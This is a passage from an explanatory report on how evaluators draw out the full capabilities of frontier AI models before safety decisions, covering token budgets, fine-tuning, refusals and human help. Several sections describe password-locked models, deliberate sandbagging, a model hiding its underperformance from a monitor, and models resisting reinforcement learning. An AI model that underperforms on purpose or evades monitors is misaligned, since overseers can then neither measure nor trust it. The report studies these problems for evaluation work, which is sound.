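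Even the scores without feedback are generous, because the study gave credit if any submission was correct, including one the model later replaced with a wrong answer. When the researchers counted only the first or last submission, scores fell on most tests. In a small pilot, having another AI model choose among the answers recovered much of the loss on some tests. A developer that reports the best of many attempts is therefore assuming that the people in its threat model can recognise a good answer or have a tool that can.

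### Larger token budgets

A token budget limits how much text a model can read and write during a task. If it is too small, the model may fail simply because it ran out. Raising the limit is easy but not always cheap, and the benefit varies enormously between tests. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared the limits that evaluators usually set with much larger ones and averaged the gains over six models released between May 2025 and March 2026:

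| Test | Usual limit (tokens) | Raised limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

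The gains in the first two rows vary a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure comes from only twelve problems. The small gains on the two software tests are unsurprising, since the usual limits were already high and the researchers less than doubled them. More strikingly, a budget about 600 times larger added almost nothing on HealthBench, perhaps because a model either knows the medical facts or doesn't, although the researchers warn that a different scaffold or a better grader might have shown a larger gain.

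Models can solve more hacking tasks when they are allowed to use more tokens. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a joint study by AISI and the security company Irregular, found that models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after the token limit rose from 10 million to 50 million. Each doubling of the limit raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. Evaluators had good reason to keep limits low for older models, which tended to stall early because they lost track of what they had done or failed to recover from mistakes. Models released since November 2025 made use of limits 10 to 50 times the usual size.

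AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase in tokens is about 4.6 doublings, so each doubling adds about 5.4 percentage points. If that pattern continued, the model would reach 50% at roughly 650 million tokens. AISI paid less than $60 for its most expensive run at the 50-million limit, so a run at 650 million might cost up to $800 if costs rose in proportion. This extrapolation is crude, because the curve has to flatten somewhere, but it suggests that an attacker willing to spend a few hundred dollars could have an even chance of success at a task the model usually fails on an ordinary budget.

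Most models' scores were still rising at AISI's largest token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* reports that all ten models tested on 71 hacking tasks were still improving at the limit of 50 million tokens. On The Last Ones, the simulated company network, three of five models were still improving at 100 million. Of the other two, the oldest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, seemed to have reached the limit of its ability, while the newest, Mythos Preview, had levelled off after completing most of the milestones. The researchers counted a model as still improving if its score rose by at least one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens, which is a low bar, so some of the remaining gains may be small.

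The newer models in the study solved harder tasks, and solved them more consistently, but much of this advantage appeared only with large budgets. An evaluator who set a low budget could therefore conclude that a new model was barely better than the last one.

Evaluators sometimes set a low token limit on purpose. AISI allows 2.5 million tokens when it measures time horizons on hacking tasks, because without the limit the newest models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. The limit lets AISI compare models and follow a trend. But these horizons understate what a determined attacker could get from the same models, so a developer should not use them unadjusted to rule out a capability.

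### Parallel agents

Evaluators can also use a budget to run several copies of a model at once. In the simplest arrangement, the copies work without communicating. This helps when a single run would start on a bad approach early and use the rest of its budget on it.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compared one long run with ten short runs that split the same total budget. A question counted as solved if at least one run succeeded. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average share of questions solved rose from 41.7% with one long run to 60.6% with ten short ones. On FrontierMath, it rose only from 62.5% to 65.3%, and three of the newest models did worse with ten short runs. The mathematics problems take sustained work, so a tenth of the budget was often too little to make progress. Ten runs did better than one only when the total budget was close to 10 million tokens.

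In a more elaborate setup, a lead agent delegates parts of the task to subagents. When OpenAI tested whether Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in a browser and an operating system, it let the model use up to 64 subagents. Astra succeeded against both targets. The result shows what the whole setup can do, but not how much the subagents contributed compared with the model, the tools and the many hours of running time.

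Developers also sell parallel computation to customers, which makes it hard to leave out of a test. GPT-5.5 Pro is GPT-5.5 run in a setting that uses parallel computation. OpenAI generally treated GPT-5.5's results as a good guide to Pro's, and tested Pro separately where it thought the setting could materially change the risk.

### Refusals and helpful-only models

Refusals lower a model's scores on the tests that matter for safety decisions. On TroubleshootingBench, which tests tacit laboratory knowledge, Astra scored 48.44%, and counting each refusal as correct raised the score to 63.46%. The difference implies that Astra refused about 15% of the questions. The adjusted score is an upper bound, because Astra would surely have got some of those questions wrong.

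The table gives both scores for three of OpenAI's biology tests, along with a middle estimate that is calculated from those two scores and excludes the refusals.

| Test | Line | Refusals count as failures | Refusals left out | Refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 57.0% | 63.5% |
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 60.2% | 63.1% |
| Published lab procedures | 54% | 41.4% | 43.1% | 45.4% |

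The way refusals are scored doesn't change the verdict on any of these tests. Astra is above the first two lines however refusals are scored, and below the third even if every refusal is counted as a correct answer. The last row is the most useful of the three for ruling out a capability, because it shows that refusals can't explain why the score is below the line, although a poor prompt or a small budget could still explain it.

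Refusal-adjusted scores can make a more cautious model look more capable. A model trained to refuse every question would get an adjusted score of 100%, whatever it knew. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests. OpenAI reports very large jumps in some scores and attributes most of the increase to its safety training.

A helpful-only model, which the developer has trained or altered to refuse little or nothing, avoids this problem because evaluators can grade its answers instead of guessing what they would have been. OpenAI used one for tests of the Critical threshold in biology, which touch on subjects that it trains its models to refuse. On the test about the protein SHP2, the helpful-only version scored 0.35, slightly below the ordinary Astra's 0.40. On a test about how viruses enter cells, it scored slightly higher than the ordinary Astra, 0.45 against 0.42,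 but still below the line of 0.75. Refusals were clearly not the reason Astra fell below these lines.

The SHP2 result also suggests that training that removes refusals may change other things about a model, or that scores of this kind vary by a few hundredths between versions. OpenAI ran both versions and reported the better score, which is a sensible rule for avoiding underestimating a model.

### Fine-tuning on similar tasks

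Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples, which for elicitation are good solutions to tasks like those in the test. It can remove habits that no prompt reliably corrects, such as giving up early, using tools clumsily or answering in the wrong style. Fine-tuning takes more skill and computing power than the other methods, and outside evaluators can't do it unless the developer gives them enough access to the model.

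Training on very few examples may be enough to raise a model's score. Taylor and colleagues repeatedly trained a weaker model on a single successful solution from a stronger one. With this method, a model that was not deliberately underperforming improved by 10 percentage points on a set of graduate-level science questions. The team kept whichever version scored highest on the test, which tends to exaggerate small gains, but 10 points is enough to move a model past many of the thresholds that developers use.

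It is hard to tell whether training has brought out an existing ability or taught a new one. In the same study, most models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after seeing one game. Their opponent always played the same way, so they could win by copying the moves from that game. METR recommends developing the elicitation on one set of tasks and testing it on another, and treating a much higher score on the first set as a warning sign. Whether newly taught abilities should count depends on the threat model. If attackers could steal or freely download the model, they could train it too, so it would matter little to the public whether the model already had the ability.

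### Testing elicitation with hidden abilities

Even when an elicitation method raises a score, evaluators don't know how much ability remains undiscovered. Researchers address this by building models whose true ability they know and then trying to recover that ability.

The usual way to build a model with hidden capabilities is password-locking. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, a 2024 paper, describes the method. The researchers train a model to reproduce a weak model's answer to a question, and a strong model's answer when the same question has a password before and after it. They also pair many questions that have a wrong password, such as a sentence about catching a swordfish, with weak answers, so that the model gives strong answers only with the right password. The finished model seems weak to anyone who doesn't know the password.

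The researchers can then compare three scores: the locked score, the score with the password, and the score after elicitation without it. A simple measure of success is

share recovered = (elicited score − locked score) / (password score − locked score)

If a password-locked model scores 20% without the password and 60% with it, and better prompts alone raise its score from 20% to 30%, the prompts have recovered a quarter of the hidden ability.

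*The Elicitation Game* (2025) used this approach to compare prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which changes a model's internal activity while it runs. The researchers tested ordinary password-locked models and their own tougher design, which used circuit-breaking to disrupt the model's internal processing when it started on a forbidden kind of task. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both designs, while steering failed. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the ability of the tougher design.

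The results on the two tasks probably differ because writing a program requires the model to get much more right. To answer a multiple-choice question, the model only has to favour one letter over a few others, and a good prompt may preserve enough of its knowledge for that. To write a working program, it has to make a long series of correct choices. If a prompt restored the model to 95% reliability on each choice, it would still complete a program that needs fifty of them only about 8% of the time. Fine-tuning has an advantage here because it changes the model itself and can undo the disruption at its source.

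*The Elicitation Game* also found signs that combinations of methods work better than single ones, and it recommends fine-tuning wherever evaluators can do it. The result on code is more relevant to capability thresholds than the result on multiple-choice questions, because most of the feared activities involve many steps. Showing that prompting works on multiple-choice questions gives an evaluator little reason to trust it on a simulated cyberattack.

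Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, the research group FAR.AI and Anthropic, made the exercise harder by turning it into a contest. One team prepared five models, two of which hid some of their abilities. The other team had to find out which ones, without knowing how the first team had trained the models. It spent up to 160 hours on prompts, test records and the models' internal activity, but judged only one of the five correctly. It wrongly flagged all three models that hid nothing, partly because the first team had given some of them odd but harmless habits, such as using double negatives.

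The investigators then got permission to train the models. Training on one solved example per test was enough to expose Cedar, one of the two models that underperformed on purpose, but the investigators still judged only two of the five models correctly. They missed the other, Oak, because it underperformed only on hacking tasks that involved tools, and they ran out of time to set up training for those. The researchers later found that training on one example would have raised Oak's score on these tasks by about 35 points, while the password raised it by only 13. By the formula above, training would have recovered well over 200% of the hidden ability, so it must also have brought out or taught something that the password did not unlock.

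The contest was about spotting dishonest models, and training was an imperfect way to do that because honest models improved too. A capability evaluation has the easier goal of finding out how well the model can do, so it matters little whether a 10-point gain comes from undoing concealment or correcting clumsiness. Training on the same kind of task as the test recovered the full hidden ability of both models, while training a model not to refuse recovered none of it. This is a risk for developers who rely on helpful-only models, because a model that never refuses may still hold back in other ways.

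These experiments may make elicitation look easier than it will be. Researchers built both offending models from the same base model and trained them to follow a fixed rule. Taylor and colleagues caution that such models may be easier to unlock than one that reasons about its situation and adapts.

### Models that underperform on purpose

A model could hold back in a test even if no researcher trained it to, for instance because it has learned that high scores on certain tests lead to restrictions. Nearly all the methods above depend on the model trying. If it isn't, it will fail even with sixteen attempts or a larger budget.

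The possibility that a model will fail on purpose limits how confidently an evaluator can rule out a capability. In the earlier invented example, the evaluator's harder work had cut the chance that a failing model is capable after all to about 5%. If one capable model in ten would deliberately fail, that chance rises to about 13%. Even if the evaluator improves the test until every capable model that tries will pass, the chance falls only to about 9%. More attempts, tokens or tools can't lower it further, because they don't affect the models that aren't trying.

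To get below that floor, a developer needs separate evidence that the model is trying. Many developers read the model's written reasoning for signs that it is holding back. In the experiment where OpenAI told Astra to do badly on purpose, it also ran an automated monitor to look for these signs. When OpenAI told the models to avoid detection as well, the monitor caught nearly all the cases for GPT-5.6 Sol but fewer than 11% for Astra. Astra was following instructions, so the result measures whether it can hide underperformance, not whether it would choose to. OpenAI still concluded that it probably could not reliably catch the model if it tried to underperform covertly.

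The other option is fine-tuning, which can change a model's behaviour without its cooperation. Taylor and colleagues recommend it for now, provided that evaluators train on the same kind of task as the test. It works best when evaluators have good solutions for the model to imitate. For tasks at the edge of what any expert can do, there may be none, so evaluators have to use reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for its own successful attempts. If the model avoids succeeding, there is nothing to reward, and in *Exploration Hacking* (2026), models that researchers had trained to underperform did resist reinforcement learning.

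## How much elicitation effort is enough

Evaluators can always try another prompt, a larger budget or more training, and any of these might raise a model's score. A developer that wants to rule out a capability therefore needs a reason to stop. It could stop once its evaluators have matched the conditions in which customers will use the model, the effort a realistic attacker could make, or the best its own team can do. It could also add a margin for methods that nobody has discovered yet.

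These standards can lead to different verdicts on the same model. In a hypothetical example, a developer treats a 50% success rate on a set of dangerous tasks as a sign that the model has crossed a threshold.

| Standard | What the evaluators do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Actual use | Run the product as customers get it, refusals included | 15% |
| Realistic attacker | Remove refusals, add public tools, spend up to $1,000 per task | 35% |
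| Developer's best team | Also use private tools and train the model on similar tasks | 48% |
| Best team plus a margin | Add 10 points for later improvements | 58% |

Testing under the conditions of actual use is most informative when the developer controls those conditions, for example when it runs the model inside its own company with a fixed set of tools. It is a poor guide to misuse, because attackers will try to get round refusals and add their own tools. The attacker standard fits misuse better, but the developer has to guess how much skill and money the attacker has. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) points out that this is especially hard when the attacker is a state, because information about states' abilities is classified.

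A developer knows what its own best team can do, so the third standard involves less guessing. But that team may do things no attacker could, or miss something that one of a million users will find. A margin allows for some of what the team missed, but the developer has to justify the size of the margin.

### What developers and the EU require

OpenAI bases its standard on a realistic attacker at the upper end of the expected range. It wants its tests to approximate everything that "the adversary contemplated by our threat model could extract" from the model. Its evaluators use the most capable settings, a version of the model that almost never refuses, and the best scaffolds available at the time. If OpenAI plans to release the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the evaluators should also fine-tune it, because anyone with the weights can do the same.

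OpenAI regards any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", since scaffolds and other methods keep improving. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a May 2026 document on legal compliance, OpenAI therefore adds safety margins and has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had.

Google adds scaffolds, computing power and other improvements to assess "systems that will likely be produced with the model", given the threat it is testing for. This could be less demanding than OpenAI's standard, because a determined attacker might be able to build a stronger system than the most likely one.

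Google accepts that outsiders may put more effort than its own testers into drawing out abilities other than AI research, but it doesn't expect any other group to put significantly more effort into AI research than it does itself. It can therefore use its own success in speeding up that research as evidence, since its best effort there is probably close to the most that anyone could achieve.

Anthropic promises to put "significant effort" into investigating the case for risk, but the main text of its policy doesn't specify which tools, budgets or training this effort must include. The policy describes the attackers in more detail, as people with a basic technical background in its threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and as a team with millions of dollars and the support of recent PhDs from top programmes in its threshold for new ones. Evaluators could work out from these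 descriptions how much effort to make, but a critic would find it difficult to show that they had made too little.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires signatories to use elicitation methods that are at least state of the art. They must also "match the model elicitation capabilities of misuse actors" in the scenario they are assessing, and match the tools and scaffolds they expect people to use with the model. Developers sign the code voluntarily, as one way to show that they are meeting their duties under the EU's AI Act.

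Under the Code, evaluators should also have enough staff and computing power, engineering support to find bugs and refusals that lower the score, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. It describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most risks and test methods.

The phrase "state of the art" is open to dispute because nobody publishes an agreed list of the best methods. *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, compares eight developers' reported practices with the Code. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, it lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 results in some weapons tests. Such a list shows which methods a developer used, but not whether those methods matched what an attacker could do.

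### METR's procedure

METR's 2024 guidelines, which sort failures by how easily evaluators could fix them, also set out a four-step procedure. It is meant to estimate what a model could do after a moderate amount of further work, without making evaluators do all of that work themselves.

1. Evaluators start with basic elicitation. They train the model to follow instructions and use tools, and give it at least a way to reason step by step, a command line and a way to manage long tasks. If they have several versions of the model or scaffold, they use the one that performs best.
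2. They run the model on a development set of practice tasks and work on the main causes of failure. They stop when they have fixed all the spurious failures, which say little about ability, and have either dealt with every other major type or dealt with the five biggest and found new types appearing.
3. They run the model on a separate set of test tasks and read the record of every failed run.
4. They adjust the score for any spurious failures that remain. They can fix the problem and repeat the run, correct the error and let the model continue, or count the run as a success. All other failures stand, if the evaluators made an honest attempt to fix that type during practice.

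Evaluators can recognise a spurious failure by checking whether an attentive person without expert knowledge would notice and correct it, and whether the model errs in the same direction each time. A little training could correct a model that always underestimates how hard a task is, but a model that errs in both directions probably lacks judgement, which is harder to fix.

The way evaluators adjust a score for spurious failures can determine whether they judge that a model has crossed a threshold. Suppose the cutoff is 50% and a model succeeds in 40 of 100 test runs, but 15 of its 60 failures are spurious. Counting those 15 as successes raises the score to 55%, above the cutoff. If the evaluators instead repeat those 15 runs and the model succeeds in seven, about the same proportion as in the other 85, the score is 47%, below the cutoff. Repeating the runs gives a better estimate of ability,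 while counting them as successes is quicker and more cautious.

Evaluators could abuse their freedom to reclassify failures, so METR treats it as a sign of gaming if excluding or repeating runs significantly lowers the score. It also wants evaluators to look for odd patterns. A low success rate on easy tasks suggests poor elicitation, while scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task suggest a problem with the task or the setup. Evaluators can check the procedure by applying it to a model whose abilities they know.

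The weak point is that the line between fixable and unfixable failures moves as methods improve. One of METR's examples of a real limitation was the difficulty of compressing everything a model needs to remember during a long task. Scaffolds with automatic summaries now often handle this. An evaluator who followed the guidelines carefully in 2024 could therefore have treated a failure as a real limitation of the model when a later scaffold would remove it.

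### Stand-ins for the attacker

METR's procedure covers how evaluators should work, but not how their effort compares with an attacker's. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, proposes a way to compare the two in Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*. The developer replaces each untrusted person in the threat model with a stand-in who is at least as dangerous, which Clymer calls a bounding adversary. If the bounding adversary can't get dangerous results from the model, the untrusted person probably can't either.

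In Clymer's example, a team of 100 full-time contractors stands in for lone terrorists. There are probably fewer such terrorists than contractors, and each contractor is likely to be more skilled. The developer then only has to compare the two groups' labour and skill, which is much easier than guessing how much of a model's ability testing has missed.

The argument becomes weaker as more people gain access. Suppose a trick would unlock a dangerous ability, and a skilled team has a 90% chance of finding it, while each ordinary user has a 0.1% chance. If n users search independently, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.999^n. With a thousand users, this is 63%, still below the team's 90%. With ten thousand, it is over 99.9%, and whoever finds the trick can publish it for everyone else.

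Discussing OpenAI's first framework in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the commentator Zvi argues that no team, however skilled, can draw out a model's full abilities the way the internet will after release. He says developers should set their thresholds with that gap in mind.

Clymer answers that the contractors can read anything published online, so they should stay ahead of any lone attacker. This works if the evaluators repeat their tests as new methods appear, but a single test before a long deployment can't account for methods published a year later. Clymer concedes that a developer probably can't find a stand-in for the entire machine learning research community, and suggests that developers forecast improvements and retest periodically. This protects the public only if the model stays on secure servers, where the developer can add safeguards or withdraw it when the results get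 worse.

### Testing a model that anyone can download

When OpenAI released its two gpt-oss models in August 2025, anyone could download the weights and keep them, so OpenAI could not rely on later corrections. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes this process, which it calls malicious fine-tuning.

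For biology, the researchers collected tasks related to creating threats and used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss on them with access to web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in an environment where it could write and run code. The resulting models still did worse than OpenAI's o3, which the company had already judged to be below its High threshold in both areas. Compared with other downloadable models, gpt-oss might have slightly increased what people could do in biology, but it did not substantially advance the frontier. OpenAI considered these results when deciding to release gpt-oss.

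The elicitation effort suited OpenAI's plan to release the gpt-oss models with open weights. Attackers could train the models, so the evaluators did too, with more expertise and better equipment than most attackers have. Testing only prompts and scaffolds would have left out training, the most powerful method available to an attacker.

The conclusion still assumes that OpenAI had assessed o3's abilities correctly, since any ability it had missed would make the comparison less reassuring. It also assumes that training methods would not improve enough to matter. The study measured what OpenAI could do in mid-2025, but people can apply later methods to the same weights for as long as copies exist.

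### Can an evaluation set an upper limit?

Barnett and Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that evaluations cannot establish an upper limit on what a model can do, because evaluators have no theory for determining when they have found the best elicitation method.

Barnett and Thiergart's main evidence comes from CyberSecEval 2, an early cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of memory flaws of a common type. Another group, Project Naptime, then gave the same model a new scaffold, and it exploited 71% of the flaws on the first attempt and all of them with several attempts. Barnett and Thiergart add that a model may pick up a missing skill while it works, so one that narrowly fails every part of a dangerous task could still complete the whole task.

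The GPT-4 Turbo result shows that a first attempt at elicitation can badly mislead, but it is weaker evidence about careful evaluations, because an evaluator who followed METR's procedure would have looked for better tools before the final test. A fair comparison would be between the results of a thorough effort and what people achieved later. A single large jump from a poor starting point can't show how big that difference usually is.

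Barnett and Thiergart also accept that misuse is an easier case. For misuse, only abilities that people can draw out matter, so evaluations could in principle work if evaluators are better than attackers at finding them. Evaluators might get this advantage from fine-tuning or access to model versions without safety training. They lose it if attackers steal the weights, so a developer that relies on this advantage must also show that its security is good enough. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet these conditions.

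They are more pessimistic about a model that pursues harmful aims of its own. Such a model might use abilities that no human has discovered, so evaluators need to do more than outperform human attackers. Clymer's method would replace the untrusted model with a version that developers have prompted or trained to show the worst it could do. But he notes that training may fail to bring out an ability if people can neither demonstrate good performance nor recognise it. Evaluators can therefore more easily rule out help for a lone attacker than rule out what a highly capable model could do by itself.

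Developers have three practical answers to the objection, each of them partial. One is to add a margin to the score. A 10-point margin would have raised GPT-4 Turbo's 5% to 15%, far below the 71% it later achieved. A margin is useful only if its size reflects how much scores have risen in comparable cases after a thorough evaluation.

Another answer is to forecast how much time remains before a dangerous ability appears by looking for precursors, which are weaker abilities that should appear first. Barnett and Thiergart object that the dangerous ability might follow sooner than expected or appear at the same time as its precursor. A better elicitation method could also raise both at once. AISI's cyber task results give their doubts some support, since new models soon outpaced even its revised trend.

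The third answer is to repeat the tests. In 2024, Google aimed to retest its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. Under its current framework, it reassesses a later version of a model when new abilities could undermine the case for its safety. Anthropic adds an analysis between its regular Risk Reports if it releases a significantly more capable model. The European Commission's Code requires developers to run lighter tests at trigger points they choose, such as a change in computing power or user access, and to review their whole framework at least every twelve months.

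The interval between tests determines how large the margin has to be. Suppose that better methods raise the score of an unchanged model by a steady amount each month. The developer should then act when the score reaches

action line = cutoff − monthly gain × (months between tests + months needed to respond)

Suppose the cutoff is 50%, scores rise 3 points a month, tests take place every six months and new safeguards take two months. Scores could then rise for eight months before the safeguards are ready, so the line for restricting a model is 50 − 3 × 8 = 26%. With monthly tests, it is 50 − 3 × 3 = 41%. A developer that tests more often can therefore keep offering a model that it would have to restrict on a slower schedule.

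This calculation assumes steady gains, so it would not have predicted a jump from 5% to 71%. But for a model on the developer's own servers, regular tests would at least limit how long such a jump went unnoticed. Together, the three answers can support the limited claim that a certain class of attackers is unlikely to reach the threshold before the developer tests again and responds. That isn't enough for a model that anyone can download, because the developer then needs something close to a permanent claim about what the model can do.

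### When more effort stops helping

Failures may become more informative as evaluators work harder, but the costs rise quickly. Suppose that evaluators try every combination of five prompts, three scaffolds and three token budgets, and run each combination ten times, for a total of 450 runs per task. At $60 a run, roughly what AISI paid for its most expensive cyber runs, a set of 70 tasks would cost almost $1.9 million, before any fine-tuning.

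Long evaluations also have drawbacks. Twenty business days is about a month, and developers now release new models every few months. A slow evaluation can delay a model that defenders and researchers would use safely, or it can finish after stronger models have appeared, as happened with the laboratory trial that Anthropic supported. OpenAI therefore runs automated tests on every covered model and reserves slower investigations, such as laboratory studies and work with outside experts, for cases where its safety group needs more evidence.

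Trying many setups can also produce a high score by luck. In the example above, there are 45 combinations for each task. If the model's true success rate is 40% with every combination, there is still a 92% chance that at least one will succeed in seven or more of its ten runs. An evaluator who reported that result would overstate the model's ability. The evaluator can avoid this with little extra work by choosing the best combination on practice tasks and then measuring it again on new ones.

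Real users may also be unable to reproduce a developer's best result. A developer can run dozens of copies of a model for days, give it private tools and train it on solutions written by the developer's own experts, none of which a beginner with an ordinary subscription can do. If the developer's threat model concerns beginners, success with those resources is weak evidence that the model has crossed the threshold.

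If a model fails a test even with expert help, good tools and a large budget, that is strong evidence that it has not crossed the capability threshold, because a beginner would have much less to work with. It can therefore make sense to test a few setups of this kind first. If the model stays far below the cutoff in all of them, the developer doesn't need to work out exactly what an attacker could do. If it exceeds the cutoff, the evaluators can reduce the budget, tools and expertise step by step to a level that the attacker in the threat model could plausibly have.

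### When easy tests are enough

Some decisions require very little elicitation. If a model crosses the cutoff with a simple prompt and the evaluators have checked that its successes are real, further elicitation can't reverse the result, although it might show that the model has also crossed the next threshold.

Low-cost tests can also be enough for weak models. METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, a sample policy, recommends them for models that are substantially behind the most advanced ones. A developer can treat its model as safe with respect to catastrophic risk if the model meets several conditions. These include being less capable overall than the leading models were at a chosen date (early 2024 in the example) and scoring well below human experts on low-cost tests of hazardous skills. The policy works because others have already tested stronger models thoroughly, so the developer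 can rely on how far its own model is behind them.

The EU's Code lets a developer rely on a comparison with a model already assessed as safe. The model being evaluated must score no higher than the safe one on light tests. The developer must also not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm, or know of any difference in its design, tools or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. More generally, the Code allows less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out the risk.

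These shortcuts can fail if the new model benefits more from elicitation than the old one. Recent models gain more from large token budgets than their predecessors did, so two models can score the same with a small budget and very differently with a large one. A developer can check for this by running both models on a small sample of tasks with a much larger budget. If the new model improves more than the old one, the small-budget comparison is not enough.

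### When to stop and what to publish

For models that are neither clearly weak nor clearly over the line, a practical rule is to stop when four conditions hold.

1. The evaluators have at least the tools, money, access and training methods that the strongest attacker in the threat model would have, given how the developer plans to release the model.
2. They have corrected the spurious failures and have some evidence that the model is trying.
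3. More work has almost stopped helping. On the practice tasks, a doubled token budget, a different scaffold and a round of fine-tuning each add only a few points.
4. The test score is still below the cutoff after the developer has added an allowance for chance and for improvements before it can test again and respond.

Suppose that a model succeeds in 15 of 100 runs on the final test. The 95% confidence interval extends up to about 24%. If better methods add 3 points a month, the next test is three months away and a response would take another month, the developer should add 12 points, for a total of 36%. A developer with a cutoff of 50% could then stop elicitation. If it planned to release the weights, however, it could not count on a later test to limit the damage, and the same rate of improvement would raise the success rate from 24% to 50% in less than nine months.

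A developer that reaches its deadline before it meets these conditions has not ruled out the capability. It can delay the decision or apply the safeguards as though the model had crossed the threshold, as OpenAI has done. If it could treat the capability as ruled out instead, it would benefit from stopping early, because weaker elicitation would produce a lower score and fewer restrictions.

Outsiders can judge whether a developer stopped too soon only if they know how hard it tried. OpenAI promises to publish the scope of its tests, the evaluations in each area and the reasons for its decision. Anthropic promises to document its evaluations and other evidence in its Risk Reports, and to disclose where it has removed something. Neither promise specifically covers elicitation effort. A developer that relies on a low score should also publish

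- the attacker and the release route it had in mind
- the versions of the model it tested and how it dealt with refusals
- the tools, token budgets, number of attempts, training and staff time it used
- the score after each major increase in effort, so that readers can see whether it was still rising
- the number of failed runs it reclassified, with the score before and after
- the margin it added, the reasons for its size, and the date or event that will lead to the next test.

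Some of these details could help an attacker, especially the exact training methods. The developer can give the sensitive details to outside reviewers and publish a summary, because readers need to know how much effort the developer made rather than how to repeat it.

METR would also have the evaluators sign a statement that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically and consider their margin sufficient. Ideally, another team would then try to beat their score, and someone would later compare the evaluators' prediction with what the model could do. If developers published these comparisons, they could base their margins on how far earlier evaluations had fallen short.

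## Measuring success with human help

A model that fails even after thorough elicitation may succeed when a person helps it. The assisted-autonomous gap is how much more often the model succeeds with help, but evaluators can't interpret it without knowing which parts of the work the person did.

### Five kinds of help

Suppose a model has to break into a web application. A person could help it in several ways, and each removes a different part of the task.

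| Help | Example | What the model no longer has to do |
|---|---|---|
| A more informative starting point | The instructions describe the flaw | Search for the flaw |
| Subtasks | "First find the account details, then get past the login check" | Plan the attack and decide what comes next |
| A hint when it is stuck | "The server is rejecting the format of your request" | Recognise a dead end and work out the cause |
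| A choice among its outputs | A person picks the best of five attack plans | Judge its own ideas |
| Steering throughout | An expert follows the work for days and redirects it | Possibly all of the above |

Steering is the hardest kind of help to define. According to OpenAI, when people search for software flaws with an AI agent, the human researcher usually directs the work, asks the agent to build on the researcher's own ideas, points it to a familiar part of the target, and keeps it out of dead ends. One person may therefore give every other kind of help while steering, and the label "human-guided" doesn't show which of them mattered.

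Evaluators can write starting information and subtasks in advance and give every model the same ones. But hints, choices and steering depend on what the model does and on who is helping, so the same model can get different scores with different helpers.

The problem with help written in advance is that its writers usually know the solution. They can leave out every false trail, which an attacker working on a new target could not do. A success with such help shows what the model can do alongside someone who already has the answer.

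### Guided and unguided runs

The most direct way to measure the effect of help is to run the same tasks with and without it. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) did this with eight models and 40 challenges from hacking competitions. In each challenge, the model has to recover a secret piece of text called a flag. In unguided runs, the model received the goal and the files. In guided runs, it also had to answer a series of questions that led up to the flag.

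In one challenge, the model had to get past a login page protected by one-time passwords. The questions were about which file revealed the account details, which file contained the flaw, which operator in that file was at fault, and what type of value would get past the check. The question about the operator named the file, so it revealed the flaw's location even to a model that had failed to find it.

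The guidance made little difference. Given one attempt per challenge, four models solved more challenges with the guidance than without it, three solved fewer and one solved the same number. The average success rate rose from 9.7% to 10.9%, an average gain of half a challenge per model. Llama 3.1 405B improved the most, from three challenges to six.

Guided and unguided runs also had different step limits. An unguided model had 15 steps for the whole challenge, while a guided one had five for each question. With five questions, the guided model could take up to 25 steps, but only five for the flag itself. This could have raised some guided scores and lowered others, so the gap between guided and unguided scores doesn't isolate the effect of the questions.

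Guidance helped models solve some harder challenges. When Zhang and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a more flexible scaffold and three attempts, the hardest challenge it solved alone had taken the fastest human team 11 minutes, while the hardest it solved with guidance had taken 2 hours 3 minutes. The models tested are far weaker than today's, but the experiment shows that guidance can have a large effect on a few difficult tasks even when its average effect is small.

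*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested a lighter form of help on nine newer models, which tried to exploit 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In the assisted runs, software sent a model a message when it had gone 50 turns without submitting anything, had used three quarters of its turns, or stopped early. The messages contained no technical advice, so they helped the model only with managing its time.

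GPT-5.5 built working attack components inside the engine for 13 flaws without the messages and 22 with them. Gemini 3.1 Pro dropped from 16 flaws without the messages to 8 with them, while technical failures that ended its runs early became about three times as common. Mythos Preview, the only model that regularly got as far as running its own code, did so for 18 flaws without the messages and 16 with them.

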